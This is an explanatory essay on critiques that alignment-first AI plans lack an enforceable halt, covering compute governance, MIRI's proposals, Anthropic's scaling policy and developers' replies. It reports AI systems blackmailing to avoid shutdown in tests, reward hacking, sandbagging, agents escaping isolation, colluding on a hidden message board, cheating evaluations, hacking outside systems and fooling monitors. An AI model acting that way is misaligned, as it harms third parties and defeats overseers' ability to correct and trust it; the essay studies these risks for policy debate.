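# The criticism that alignment-first AI safety plans have no enforceable way to halt

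## What the critics say is missing from alignment-first plans

An alignment-first plan aims to develop advanced AI safely by relying mainly on alignment techniques, which must keep working as AI grows more capable. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. These plans matter most for superintelligence (ASI), which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built ASI, but many AI companies openly aim to.

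Critics argue that if alignment techniques fail, or if nobody can show that they worked, only the developer's own decision can stop the next training run, and a developer racing against others has strong reasons to continue. They want an enforceable fallback, meaning a stop that works even against the developer's wishes. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, goes further, arguing that even if one brilliant scientist solved alignment, nobody could stop a different company or country from rushing ahead without the solution.

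*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, describes and rejects a plan it calls a "US National Project". The US government would take a leading role in AI development, protect the work from theft and try to stay ahead of China. The project would then use AI to automate AI research, speeding up progress until it produced superintelligence. If the superintelligence turned out to be aligned, the government would use it to gain a decisive advantage over other states and shut down competing projects. The plan's way of halting AI development therefore applies to rivals, and becomes available only after alignment has succeeded. The team lists how the project would recognise that its own strategy had become too dangerous as an open research question. The sketch draws on writing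 by Leopold Aschenbrenner and by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the team warns that it may have misrepresented other people's positions in filling in the details.

### Who the critics are

MIRI, founded in 2000, began with technical alignment research and turned towards policy from 2023. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most advanced models of the day) worldwide. Andrea Miotti founded and runs the nonprofit ControlAI. *The Direct Institutional Plan* lists the laws ControlAI wants countries to adopt, including a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence and a licensing system for advanced AI. Pause advocates are a looser group. Their largest recent showing was a statement in late 2025, in which tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence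 until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for building it. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for the scenario *AI 2027*, followed it with *AI 2040*, which recommends that the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040, about ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario.

These groups share a complaint but disagree about the prospects for alignment. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight that would keep humans in control of much smarter machines. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current pace will not allow it, according to the summary of an interview in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures researchers also think people can slow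 the arrival of superintelligence but not prevent it. They therefore criticize the race more than alignment work itself. Their view is still relevant to the dispute because a slowdown that rivals can trust needs many of the same mechanisms as a full stop.

### Training, compute and the case for chips as the handle

Developers train a modern AI model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the huge set of numbers that make up the model, against examples until it performs well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in a smaller stage called post-training.

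A halt can apply to training, inference or both, and the choice depends on when the halt begins. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that once a dangerous system exists, limits on training matter much less and governments have to focus on who can run it.

Compute is the processing power that training and inference use. A model's training compute is usually measured as the total number of FLOPs (floating-point operations), each a single arithmetic operation on a chip, that went into training it. Many proposals for regulating AI set a training compute threshold, a FLOP total above which a developer needs approval for a training run or may not carry it out at all.

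The largest known training run that Epoch AI, a research group, lists in an overview of its findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A reasonable working rate for Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, is 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to complete the run, and a hundred thousand would need a little under five months. Epoch AI also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so newer runs of unpublished size may well be larger.

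The critics focus on chips because of this need for hardware. Chips have to be made, shipped, plugged in and cooled, whereas a research idea or a file of weights can cross a border in a message. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives four reasons for treating compute as the convenient place to intervene: chips in large numbers are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and their supply chain is narrow.

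The evidence for the first three is fairly good. Miotti notes that large AI data centres draw as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. By Epoch AI's count, the largest site in late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with computing power equal to about 760,000 H100s, and the computing power of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. No one could hide a building that size for long, though a state might hide a much smaller one.

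Supply is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only builder of the lithography machines that the process requires, and the American company Nvidia supplies most of the leading designs. An AI processor also needs fast memory stacked close to it and special packaging to join the two. Epoch AI reports that TSMC essentially controls the packaging, while three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory by value, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processor dies. Limits on packaging or memory could therefore be useful controls, because they would affect AI far more than phones and laptops.

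Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The dataset misses some chips, so the true share is uncertain, but the US government could start with these five American companies if it wanted to know how most of the tracked compute was being used.

Control over compute may not last. Algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed for a given capability, so a dangerous project would need fewer chips. Countries may also build their own chip industries. The MIRI team concedes both points, and calls compute a useful point of control at present without promising that it will remain one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training spread across many sites has already made many AI projects less dependent on large central facilities,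 and so has distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy, it weakens control over who has existing capabilities more than control over who develops new ones.

### The off switch and the halt

MIRI distinguishes the off switch from the halt, which public argument tends to conflate. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI activity worldwide on demand. It would include knowing where the chips are, having the authority to order a shutdown, and having a way for one party to verify that another is keeping to an agreement. The halt is the use of that capacity to enforce a long, worldwide stop to frontier AI development.

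The MIRI team also describes using the switch in stages, which might start with an emergency response to a single rogue system, continue with a pause of months or years, and end in a moratorium that could last decades. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper adds that many AI activities, such as the use of narrow systems on medical problems, would probably continue during the moratorium.

A person can want an off switch for AI without wanting to use it. MIRI's Malo Bourgon told a Canadian parliamentary committee that having an off switch means being able to impose strenuous restrictions on the most powerful general systems if the political will appears, not shutting down all AI development (openparliament.ca). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, also supported having that ability. In a newsletter discussing the paper by Barnett and colleagues, Clark (2025) wrote that "we should definitely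 have the ability to choose to slowdown or stop".

MIRI regards a halt as the only sufficient response to the present situation, and recommends starting with the switch where a halt is not yet politically possible. It probably underestimates the objections when it says that the switch alone "should be uncontroversial". Tracking chips and placing inspectors in data centres are intrusive even if nobody ever orders a stop, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that such measures would significantly expand international governmental authority over AI. Someone who fears that authority more than they fear AI has a reason to oppose building the switch as well as using it.

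### Four questions for any stopping mechanism

Many arrangements could count as a way to stop AI development, from a company's internal rules, such as Anthropic's scaling policy, to a treaty among the great powers. MIRI holds that an international agreement would have to specify what it permits and prohibits, how the parties verify compliance, and how they handle violations. That list and the design questions in the MIRI team's longer paper can be condensed into four questions that help compare such different mechanisms.

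1. What triggers it? The trigger could be a test result, an accident or a political decision. False alarms would be expensive, and a stop that comes too late is worthless. Some proposals count on a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that alerts governments in time, but MIRI cautions that there is no guarantee of getting one.

2. Who decides? Candidates include a company's board, a national government, a coalition of states and the UN Security Council. The answer is unclear even within one country: the MIRI team lists as an open question whether a US president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so, and under what legal powers.

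3. What physically enforces it? If a developer ignores the order, something has to happen to its chips. Inspectors might already be in the building, or the authorities might cut the power or block new deliveries. A fine, by itself, leaves the machines running.

4. Whom does it cover? A unilateral pause is a stop by one company or country without a matching stop by its rivals. Other mechanisms bind every developer in a country, or every country in a coalition. Coverage also has a technical side, since a rule that limits large training runs may leave post-training and inference alone.

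The two main objections to a halt concern the second and fourth of these. The first objection is that governments will never agree to one. The critics concede that governments have not agreed so far. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a model treaty for MIRI, write that the political will for it does not yet exist, and Miotti finds minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation. The other objection is leakage, the movement of restricted development to firms, countries or computers outside the restriction. The critics accept that this is a problem too. Scher and colleagues expect other parties to continue towards superintelligence if only the cautious ones stop. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* rejects a purely domestic ban on building data centres and proposes a global prohibition through conditional agreements, so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage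 by acting alone. The obvious way to reduce leakage is to cover more countries, but that requires more governments to agree.

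## Why critics think alignment work needs a fallback

The case for an enforceable fallback depends on four claims: alignment has a real chance of failing, a failure in a superintelligent system would be permanent, nobody can tell beforehand when systems become that dangerous, and developers racing each other will not stop on their own. People can accept all four and still expect alignment to work.

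### The premises

Scher and colleagues argue that alignment could fail because nobody can give a model a chosen goal by adjusting its weights by hand. They also point to easier problems that developers have not solved. Users can still talk leading models into giving answers that developers tried to block. Models still lie to users and still find ways to score well on a task without really doing it, which is known as reward hacking. These problems show that developers sometimes get behaviour they did not ask for, though they do not prove that a superintelligence would turn against people.

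Scher and colleagues admit that they do not fully defend their view that alignment is off track, but they don't think they need to. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences in which 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They argue that nuclear engineers take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

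The claim about permanence separates AI from most other dangerous technologies. AI that remains a tool could cause unprecedented catastrophes, but Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive them. They worry more about AI that could permanently disempower people. They expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at that level of capability, when nobody could correct a mistake. This is probably the most contestable of the four claims. If serious failures appear first in weaker systems, developers can learn from them, much as aircraft engineers learn from crashes.

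Scher and colleagues write that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, and conclude that limits should be conservative. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving shares this worry. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects the answers to come too late and puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

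Critics distrust tests of finished models as well as predictions about future ones. MIRI warns that a model may deliberately underperform on a test or pretend to be aligned. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge and Miotti (2026) add that a test can show that a model has some ability or goal but cannot show that it lacks one. They also point out that testing an agent (an AI system that takes actions on a computer by itself) means running it, so a strong enough agent could do damage during the test.

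Some developers concede much of this. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them, and finds it increasingly difficult to tell how capable the resulting systems are.

The remaining claim is that developers will not stop themselves. Scher and colleagues describe a collective action problem in which companies race despite worrying about catastrophe. Their example is Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him.

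ControlAI's earlier work makes the same point about company promises. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, attacked responsible scaling policies, in which a company undertakes to test its models for dangerous capabilities and manage the risks it finds. They found five faults:

- The burden of proof is backwards. A company may continue until somebody shows that its model is dangerous, whereas a nuclear operator has to show that its plant is safe.
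- Nobody outside the company enforces the policy, and a company may break it if it thinks a competitor poses a greater risk.
- The safeguards that the most advanced systems would need do not exist yet.
- The policies do not say what a company must do once it finds a danger.
- The tests cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of.

The complaint about missing commitments has held up least well. Bilge and Miotti themselves note that OpenAI's current framework calls for halting development if a model reaches "critical" ability in cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it improved security, and said that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. But the complaint about enforcement still applies, because OpenAI paused voluntarily and will decide for itself when to resume.

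Besides a cap on training compute, Miotti and Wasil wanted a "kill switch", an emergency system that would let regulators stop AI development or withdraw a model from use. They proposed regular drills in which regulators would time how long it took to end a training run. The drills are sensible because an unrehearsed shutdown could easily fail in an emergency.

### Whether AI could do the alignment research

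One objection is that AI itself might solve alignment. Human researchers are few and slow, while a developer could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher at once. If they could finish the job in a year or two, a short pause might be enough, and nobody would need a way to enforce a halt lasting decades. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to automate alignment research and later disbanded it. Anthropic's Alignment Science team has a similar aim.

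Scher and colleagues argue that early systems that match human researchers may be too weak to solve the alignment of superintelligence quickly. Stronger systems would have a better chance, but building them means taking the risk that the research is supposed to remove. In their view, the plan can work only if there is a level of capability at which AI is good enough to solve the problem and still safe enough to work on it, and if developers recognise that level when they reach it.

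Scher and colleagues add a condition that applies even to the early systems. Either those systems must already be aligned, and so genuinely trying to help, or developers must be able to get useful work out of them even if they are misaligned, an approach researchers call AI control. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely on their face, and doubt that anyone could justify much confidence that either had worked. An untrustworthy AI researcher is an especially awkward problem in this field because people would use the methods it develops to decide which AI systems to trust.

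The MIRI team grants that automated research might succeed under a detailed plan carried out far more cautiously than the field works today, but it considers this an irresponsible gamble and complains that the companies have not published such plans. The dilemma is therefore an argument against relying on automated research without a fallback. It would not rule out using AI systems that already existed to do research during a halt.

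### MIRI's comparison of four trajectories

MIRI's team came to prefer a halt by comparing four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates each response on four risks: loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals; misuse by malicious or careless people; war between great powers; and lock-in, a lasting bad order such as a global dictatorship.

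| Trajectory | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The light-touch trajectory is close to the present arrangement, in which governments mostly leave AI development to companies. The team rates its risk of loss of control as high because MIRI thinks current methods will likely lead to that outcome, and this trajectory does nothing to change them. Companies race each other, and governments have few controls to use if something goes wrong. The team also rates the risk of misuse as high because companies would probably release very capable models openly, and it thinks biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

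A US national project to race to superintelligence would carry less risk of misuse than a light-touch approach, because the state would guard the technology. But it would have the same alignment problem, and it would give other powers a reason to attack before it succeeded.

In a sabotage scenario, countries keep AI weak by damaging one another's projects or threatening to, for instance with cyberattacks on data centres. This slows development, which is why the risk of loss of control is rated medium. The balance is delicate because each project's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival states to look in and interfere. MIRI notes that even if countries stopped racing for military advantage, they might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

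The "off switch and halt" proposal gets a medium rating for lock-in risk because any coordinated control of AI concentrates power. MIRI thinks this risk would be greater if a halt came after one country had gained a decisive advantage.

These ratings are the team's judgments, not the results of a model or survey, and most of the contrast comes from a prior belief about whether current methods will produce aligned systems. A reader who thinks they probably will would lower the loss-of-control rating for light-touch and the national project, and the halt would lose most of its lead. The "low" ratings also seem to apply only if the halt is in place and holds. The team lists "difficult to implement" and "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks, but neither affects the ratings. A government choosing a policy would want to know how likely an attempted halt is to succeed, as well as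 how good a successful one would be.

### Building the brakes

Someone can argue for a fallback without sharing MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes on this subject only for himself. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he says that safe development needs progress on making AI safe, an ability to evaluate risk, and an ability to restrain development when safety requires it. He argues that even if AI systems do nearly all the alignment research, they will need time, and only restraint can provide it.

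Carlsmith then challenges people who accept that some realistic futures require a slowdown but oppose any means of imposing one. He writes that their position in those futures amounts to "our plan is to die". An opponent can avoid this conclusion by denying that such futures are realistic, or by arguing that imposing a slowdown would do more harm than good. Carlsmith takes the harms seriously. He worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or give ground to authoritarian states. A badly run slowdown could also cause a political backlash without improving safety.

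Carlsmith most firmly supports "building the brakes", which means having the option to slow down if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. This is close to MIRI's off switch, but with less commitment to using it. A single developer with a lead over its rivals can use that lead to slow down, but only for as long as it lasts. Carlsmith is more hopeful about national regulation, and would make it illegal to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that clear safety standards were met. He expects agreement between countries to be much harder.

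Getting countries to halt may be easier than people assume. Carlsmith sketches a race between two countries in which building superintelligence first carries a 50% chance of extinction and letting the rival build it first carries 60%. If the rival is going to rush, rushing is therefore the safer choice. But if the chance falls to 10% when neither country rushes, then rushing while the rival holds back adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and a country could easily decide that winning is not worth it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would gain by rushing whatever the other did. The numbers are invented, and Carlsmith warns that a government that does not believe in the risk may rush regardless. If the real situation resembles the example, a fallback could work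 largely by assuring each country that the others were holding back, without having to force every country to act against its own interests.

Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want the safety community to give up technical work and focus on restraint. He thinks alignment research, especially on making automated researchers safe, is well worth doing even for people who expect it to be hard.

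Campaigners for a pause put more weight on urgency. In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the superintelligence race, Anthony Aguirre responded for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called for a pause in 2023. His *Statement* (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but said that the urgency demanded practical solutions. A day earlier, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, had urged governments to ban superintelligence now and not wait for "another warning shot". Miotti thinks there is already enough evidence to act, whereas Carlsmith would prepare the means to stop and use them if the evidence warranted it.

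### How much a fallback would be worth

The value of waiting for evidence depends heavily on whether the evidence would arrive in time. Suppose that alignment fails in a dangerous system with probability f. If it fails, people notice in time to act with probability n, and if they notice, the stop works with probability s. The fallback prevents disaster only when people notice and the stop works, so it catches a share ns of the failures. The remaining risk is:

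f(1 − ns)

Carlsmith's three needs fit this expression closely: safety progress lowers f, risk evaluation raises n and restraint raises s.

If f = 20%, n = 50% and s = 60% (illustrative numbers, not anyone's estimates), the fallback catches 30% of failures and lowers the risk from 20% to 14%. If people have only a 10% chance of noticing in time, the fallback catches 6% of failures and the risk is 18.8%, hardly better than with no fallback. Stronger enforcement would then help little, because even a stop that never failed would leave a risk of 18%.

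The fallback reduces risk by f × n × s, so the reduction also depends on f, the probability that alignment fails. With the original values of n and s, the fallback removes six percentage points of risk if f is 20%, but only 0.3 points if f is 1%. The smaller reduction might not justify putting inspectors in every large data centre, unless one considers extinction bad enough to justify them anyway. Much of the disagreement over whether a fallback is worth building is about the value of f.

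MIRI responds to a low n by no longer relying on a warning. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, partly because controlling a system that already exists requires more intrusive measures. This removes n from the formula, leaving a risk of f(1 − s), or 8% with f still at 20% and s at 60%. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that a successful halt lasts until researchers have solved alignment, and that stopping the whole world early is no harder than stopping it after an alarm.

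The formula also leaves out the downsides of an early halt, which the world would bear even in the 80% of cases in which alignment would have worked anyway. Halting only after a warning avoids most of these downsides, but it protects people only if the warning comes.

### The developers' reply

Researchers at the leading companies answer that they can now measure alignment and improve it from one model to the next. The most confident recent statement of this view is *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic, which argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable.

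Leike's main evidence comes from automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as the model under test learning that people are about to shut it down. The agent tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a separate model grades the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period.

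Simple remedies also worked. In staged tests, many earlier models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. After Anthropic added training material aimed at this behaviour, the rate fell to practically zero and stayed there. Earlier in 2025, Leike was nervous enough about the trend to write an internal memo, which he says has not held up well.

A critic will ask whether the models had merely learned to recognise a test. Leike's team found some of that awareness in Opus 4.5 and removed a set of training data that was causing much of it. The final model was both less aware of being tested and less misaligned, whereas one would expect it to become more misaligned if it had behaved well only because it recognised the tests. This is good evidence, although it concerns one model and Leike calls the auditing method very imperfect.

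Leike also has an answer to MIRI's dilemma. He argues that developers need only a system about as good as they are at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. Human researchers could check the system's work because it would be in their own field, and if people could eventually solve the problem, a system at their level could too. By early 2026, Claude was already writing almost all of Anthropic's research code and reading most of the transcripts from tests. Leike expects the rest to come through small improvements, with safeguards adjusted at each step.

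If that is right, each model would be only a little more capable than the last, so a new kind of failure should first appear in a system too weak to do lasting harm. The developer could then correct it before going on. In the formula, f would be low and n high, and stopping would usually mean delaying one company's next model.

Company practice partly follows this approach. Anthropic's risk report on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, concluded that the model probably had no dangerous long-term goals, but also recorded that it was willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run that rewards a model for results. It still describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk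 that other safety-critical industries use, as an aspiration.

Despite his confidence, Leike calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem, because people will no longer be able to follow what the systems are doing and will have to improve scores on tests they cannot fully check. His team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge. He also expects automated AI research to speed up progress in capabilities, which may leave little time for the last part of the alignment work.

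One reader who replied to the essay added that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, while copies of one model doing the research would tend to make the same mistakes everywhere, in choices too small and numerous for people to check. That seems a serious problem for Leike's plan, which relies on reviewing the work to provide safety.

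Other insiders are more cautious. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but thinks the improvement has not kept up with the stakes. He rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to hand the problem to AI. But he considers a pause impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well. The good news he valued most in March 2026 was that models showed little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers could use some models to monitor others.

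### What the 2026 incidents add

Four months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents colluded on a large scale. During cybersecurity tests, they got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that nobody had told them to target it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and one investigator from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The Redwood investigator's summary, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board over seven days in July, and that agents coordinated over several days to cheat on the evaluation.

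OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Bilge and Miotti add that the message board went unnoticed for months.

Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, SecurityWeek reported. The review missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found only in August while gathering material for METR. That batch contained a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January.

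Both sides can cite this record. The trouble showed early, in systems that could not do irreversible damage, and Bilge and Miotti accept that the harm to Hugging Face was limited. Developers then made changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company checked recent internal tests run inside its isolation software and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems, though models had exploited some mistakes in the setup. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of containment, alignment testing and monitoring from research to public release.

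The incidents are also weak evidence for the failure MIRI fears most, an AI takeover, because the agents behaved more as if they were cheating to complete a task than planning to seize power. In a progress report published in June, before the Hugging Face attack came to light, METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken such extreme steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. Pachocki notes that the agents in the July attack still refrained from manipulating people, although they ignored other limits they had learned.

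The record gives much less support to the claim that developers would notice in time. Two of the companies with the most resources for detection took days to notice in one case and about seven months in the other. METR's June report found that monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality, and that agents could disable or fool them. A delay of months was tolerable with the systems of early 2026, but a more capable system could do far more in that time. The collusion also weakens Barak's hope of using models to monitor other models, at least where the monitoring model might have reasons to cooperate with the one it monitors.

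Repairs made after an incident can also mislead. If a developer trains away every fault its tests reveal, the model will pass those tests whether the training removed the causes or only the visible signs. That might lower f and n together. Leike's result with Opus 4.5 suggests that this is not mainly what has happened so far.

Monitoring may also get harder. OpenAI has mainly monitored its models by reading the reasoning they write out before they act. In June, METR found that this was likely to work for the most advanced models because they still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. By September, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, because models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. He thinks the problem may be fixable, but expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to hold back AI progress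 increasingly often.

Pachocki, the chief scientist of a company that is still building an automated AI researcher, believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce widely required safety standards, which would be a kind of enforceable fallback. He would let a developer continue once it had shown that its next system was safe, but MIRI doubts that anyone yet knows how to show this.

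## What could stop a developer today

Pachocki wants outside bodies to enforce safety standards, but today the company developing a model almost always decides whether to stop. Developers have published policies on when they would pause, and a few have held back a model or interrupted training. American officials could ask a court to shut down a dangerous system, but they have no quick, lawful way to cut its power. Members of the House of Representatives have proposed a "kill switch" law, which would apply to rogue models, not to AI development in general.

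### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), in which Williams and Freund give their own views on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation. The RSP matched levels of AI capability with the sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), that Anthropic thought each level would need. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

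The promise covered training as well as release. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, that the system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place.

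The first version of Anthropic's policy already allowed the company to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic widened this exception in the second version, from October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into asking the US government to regulate. Imminent global catastrophes are rare, but any leading developer should expect to face a competitor with weaker safeguards, so the wider exception could easily have nullified the promise.

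Anthropic could also change the requirements itself. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that on 14 May 2025 the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some models that same month. It justified the narrower standard by saying that few employees could steal a model and that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may well be right, but a company that can amend a requirement in the month it takes effect is under little outside constraint.

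The trigger was also a problem. When it announced the next version, Anthropic (2026) admitted that preset capability levels had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

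The same difficulty arose with AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of one of its entry-level researchers. If the model had reached that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and needed more subjective judgment than it liked. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold.

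### Version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer implies that Anthropic will pause whenever it cannot keep risks acceptable. The policy now separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights is now only a recommendation for the industry.

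Anthropic justifies the change with the argument against a unilateral pause, which it presents as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced systems. The announcement adds that the US government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the old policy's safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the strictest security standard in its own scheme as "currently not possible".

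What remains of the pause is in Appendix A of the policy, which concerns "highly capable" models. As Anthropic first defined the term, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The company promises to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It has developed a highly capable model, or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
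- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

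These commitments don't cover the situation critics worry about most, in which several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no lead, and its competitors would not all be careful, so the policy would not require it to wait. It also would not have to wait if it were uncertain, because both commitments depend on good evidence about models that competitors keep secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

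At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether to go ahead with a model. If their case relies heavily on arguing that other companies' models are just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must also approve it. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of the company's reasoning but cannot block a model.

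Anthropic has amended its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four times since version 3.0. After readers asked whether that version still allowed a pause, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it could pause whenever it thought appropriate. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed on 2 December, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. This addition has some value because it tells employees and the public that Anthropic would consider a pause, but it gives nobody the power to require one.

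### Whether the old promise was worth keeping

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they feared that dropping the pause commitment would make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a published report that admits high risk but still justifies the release would have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

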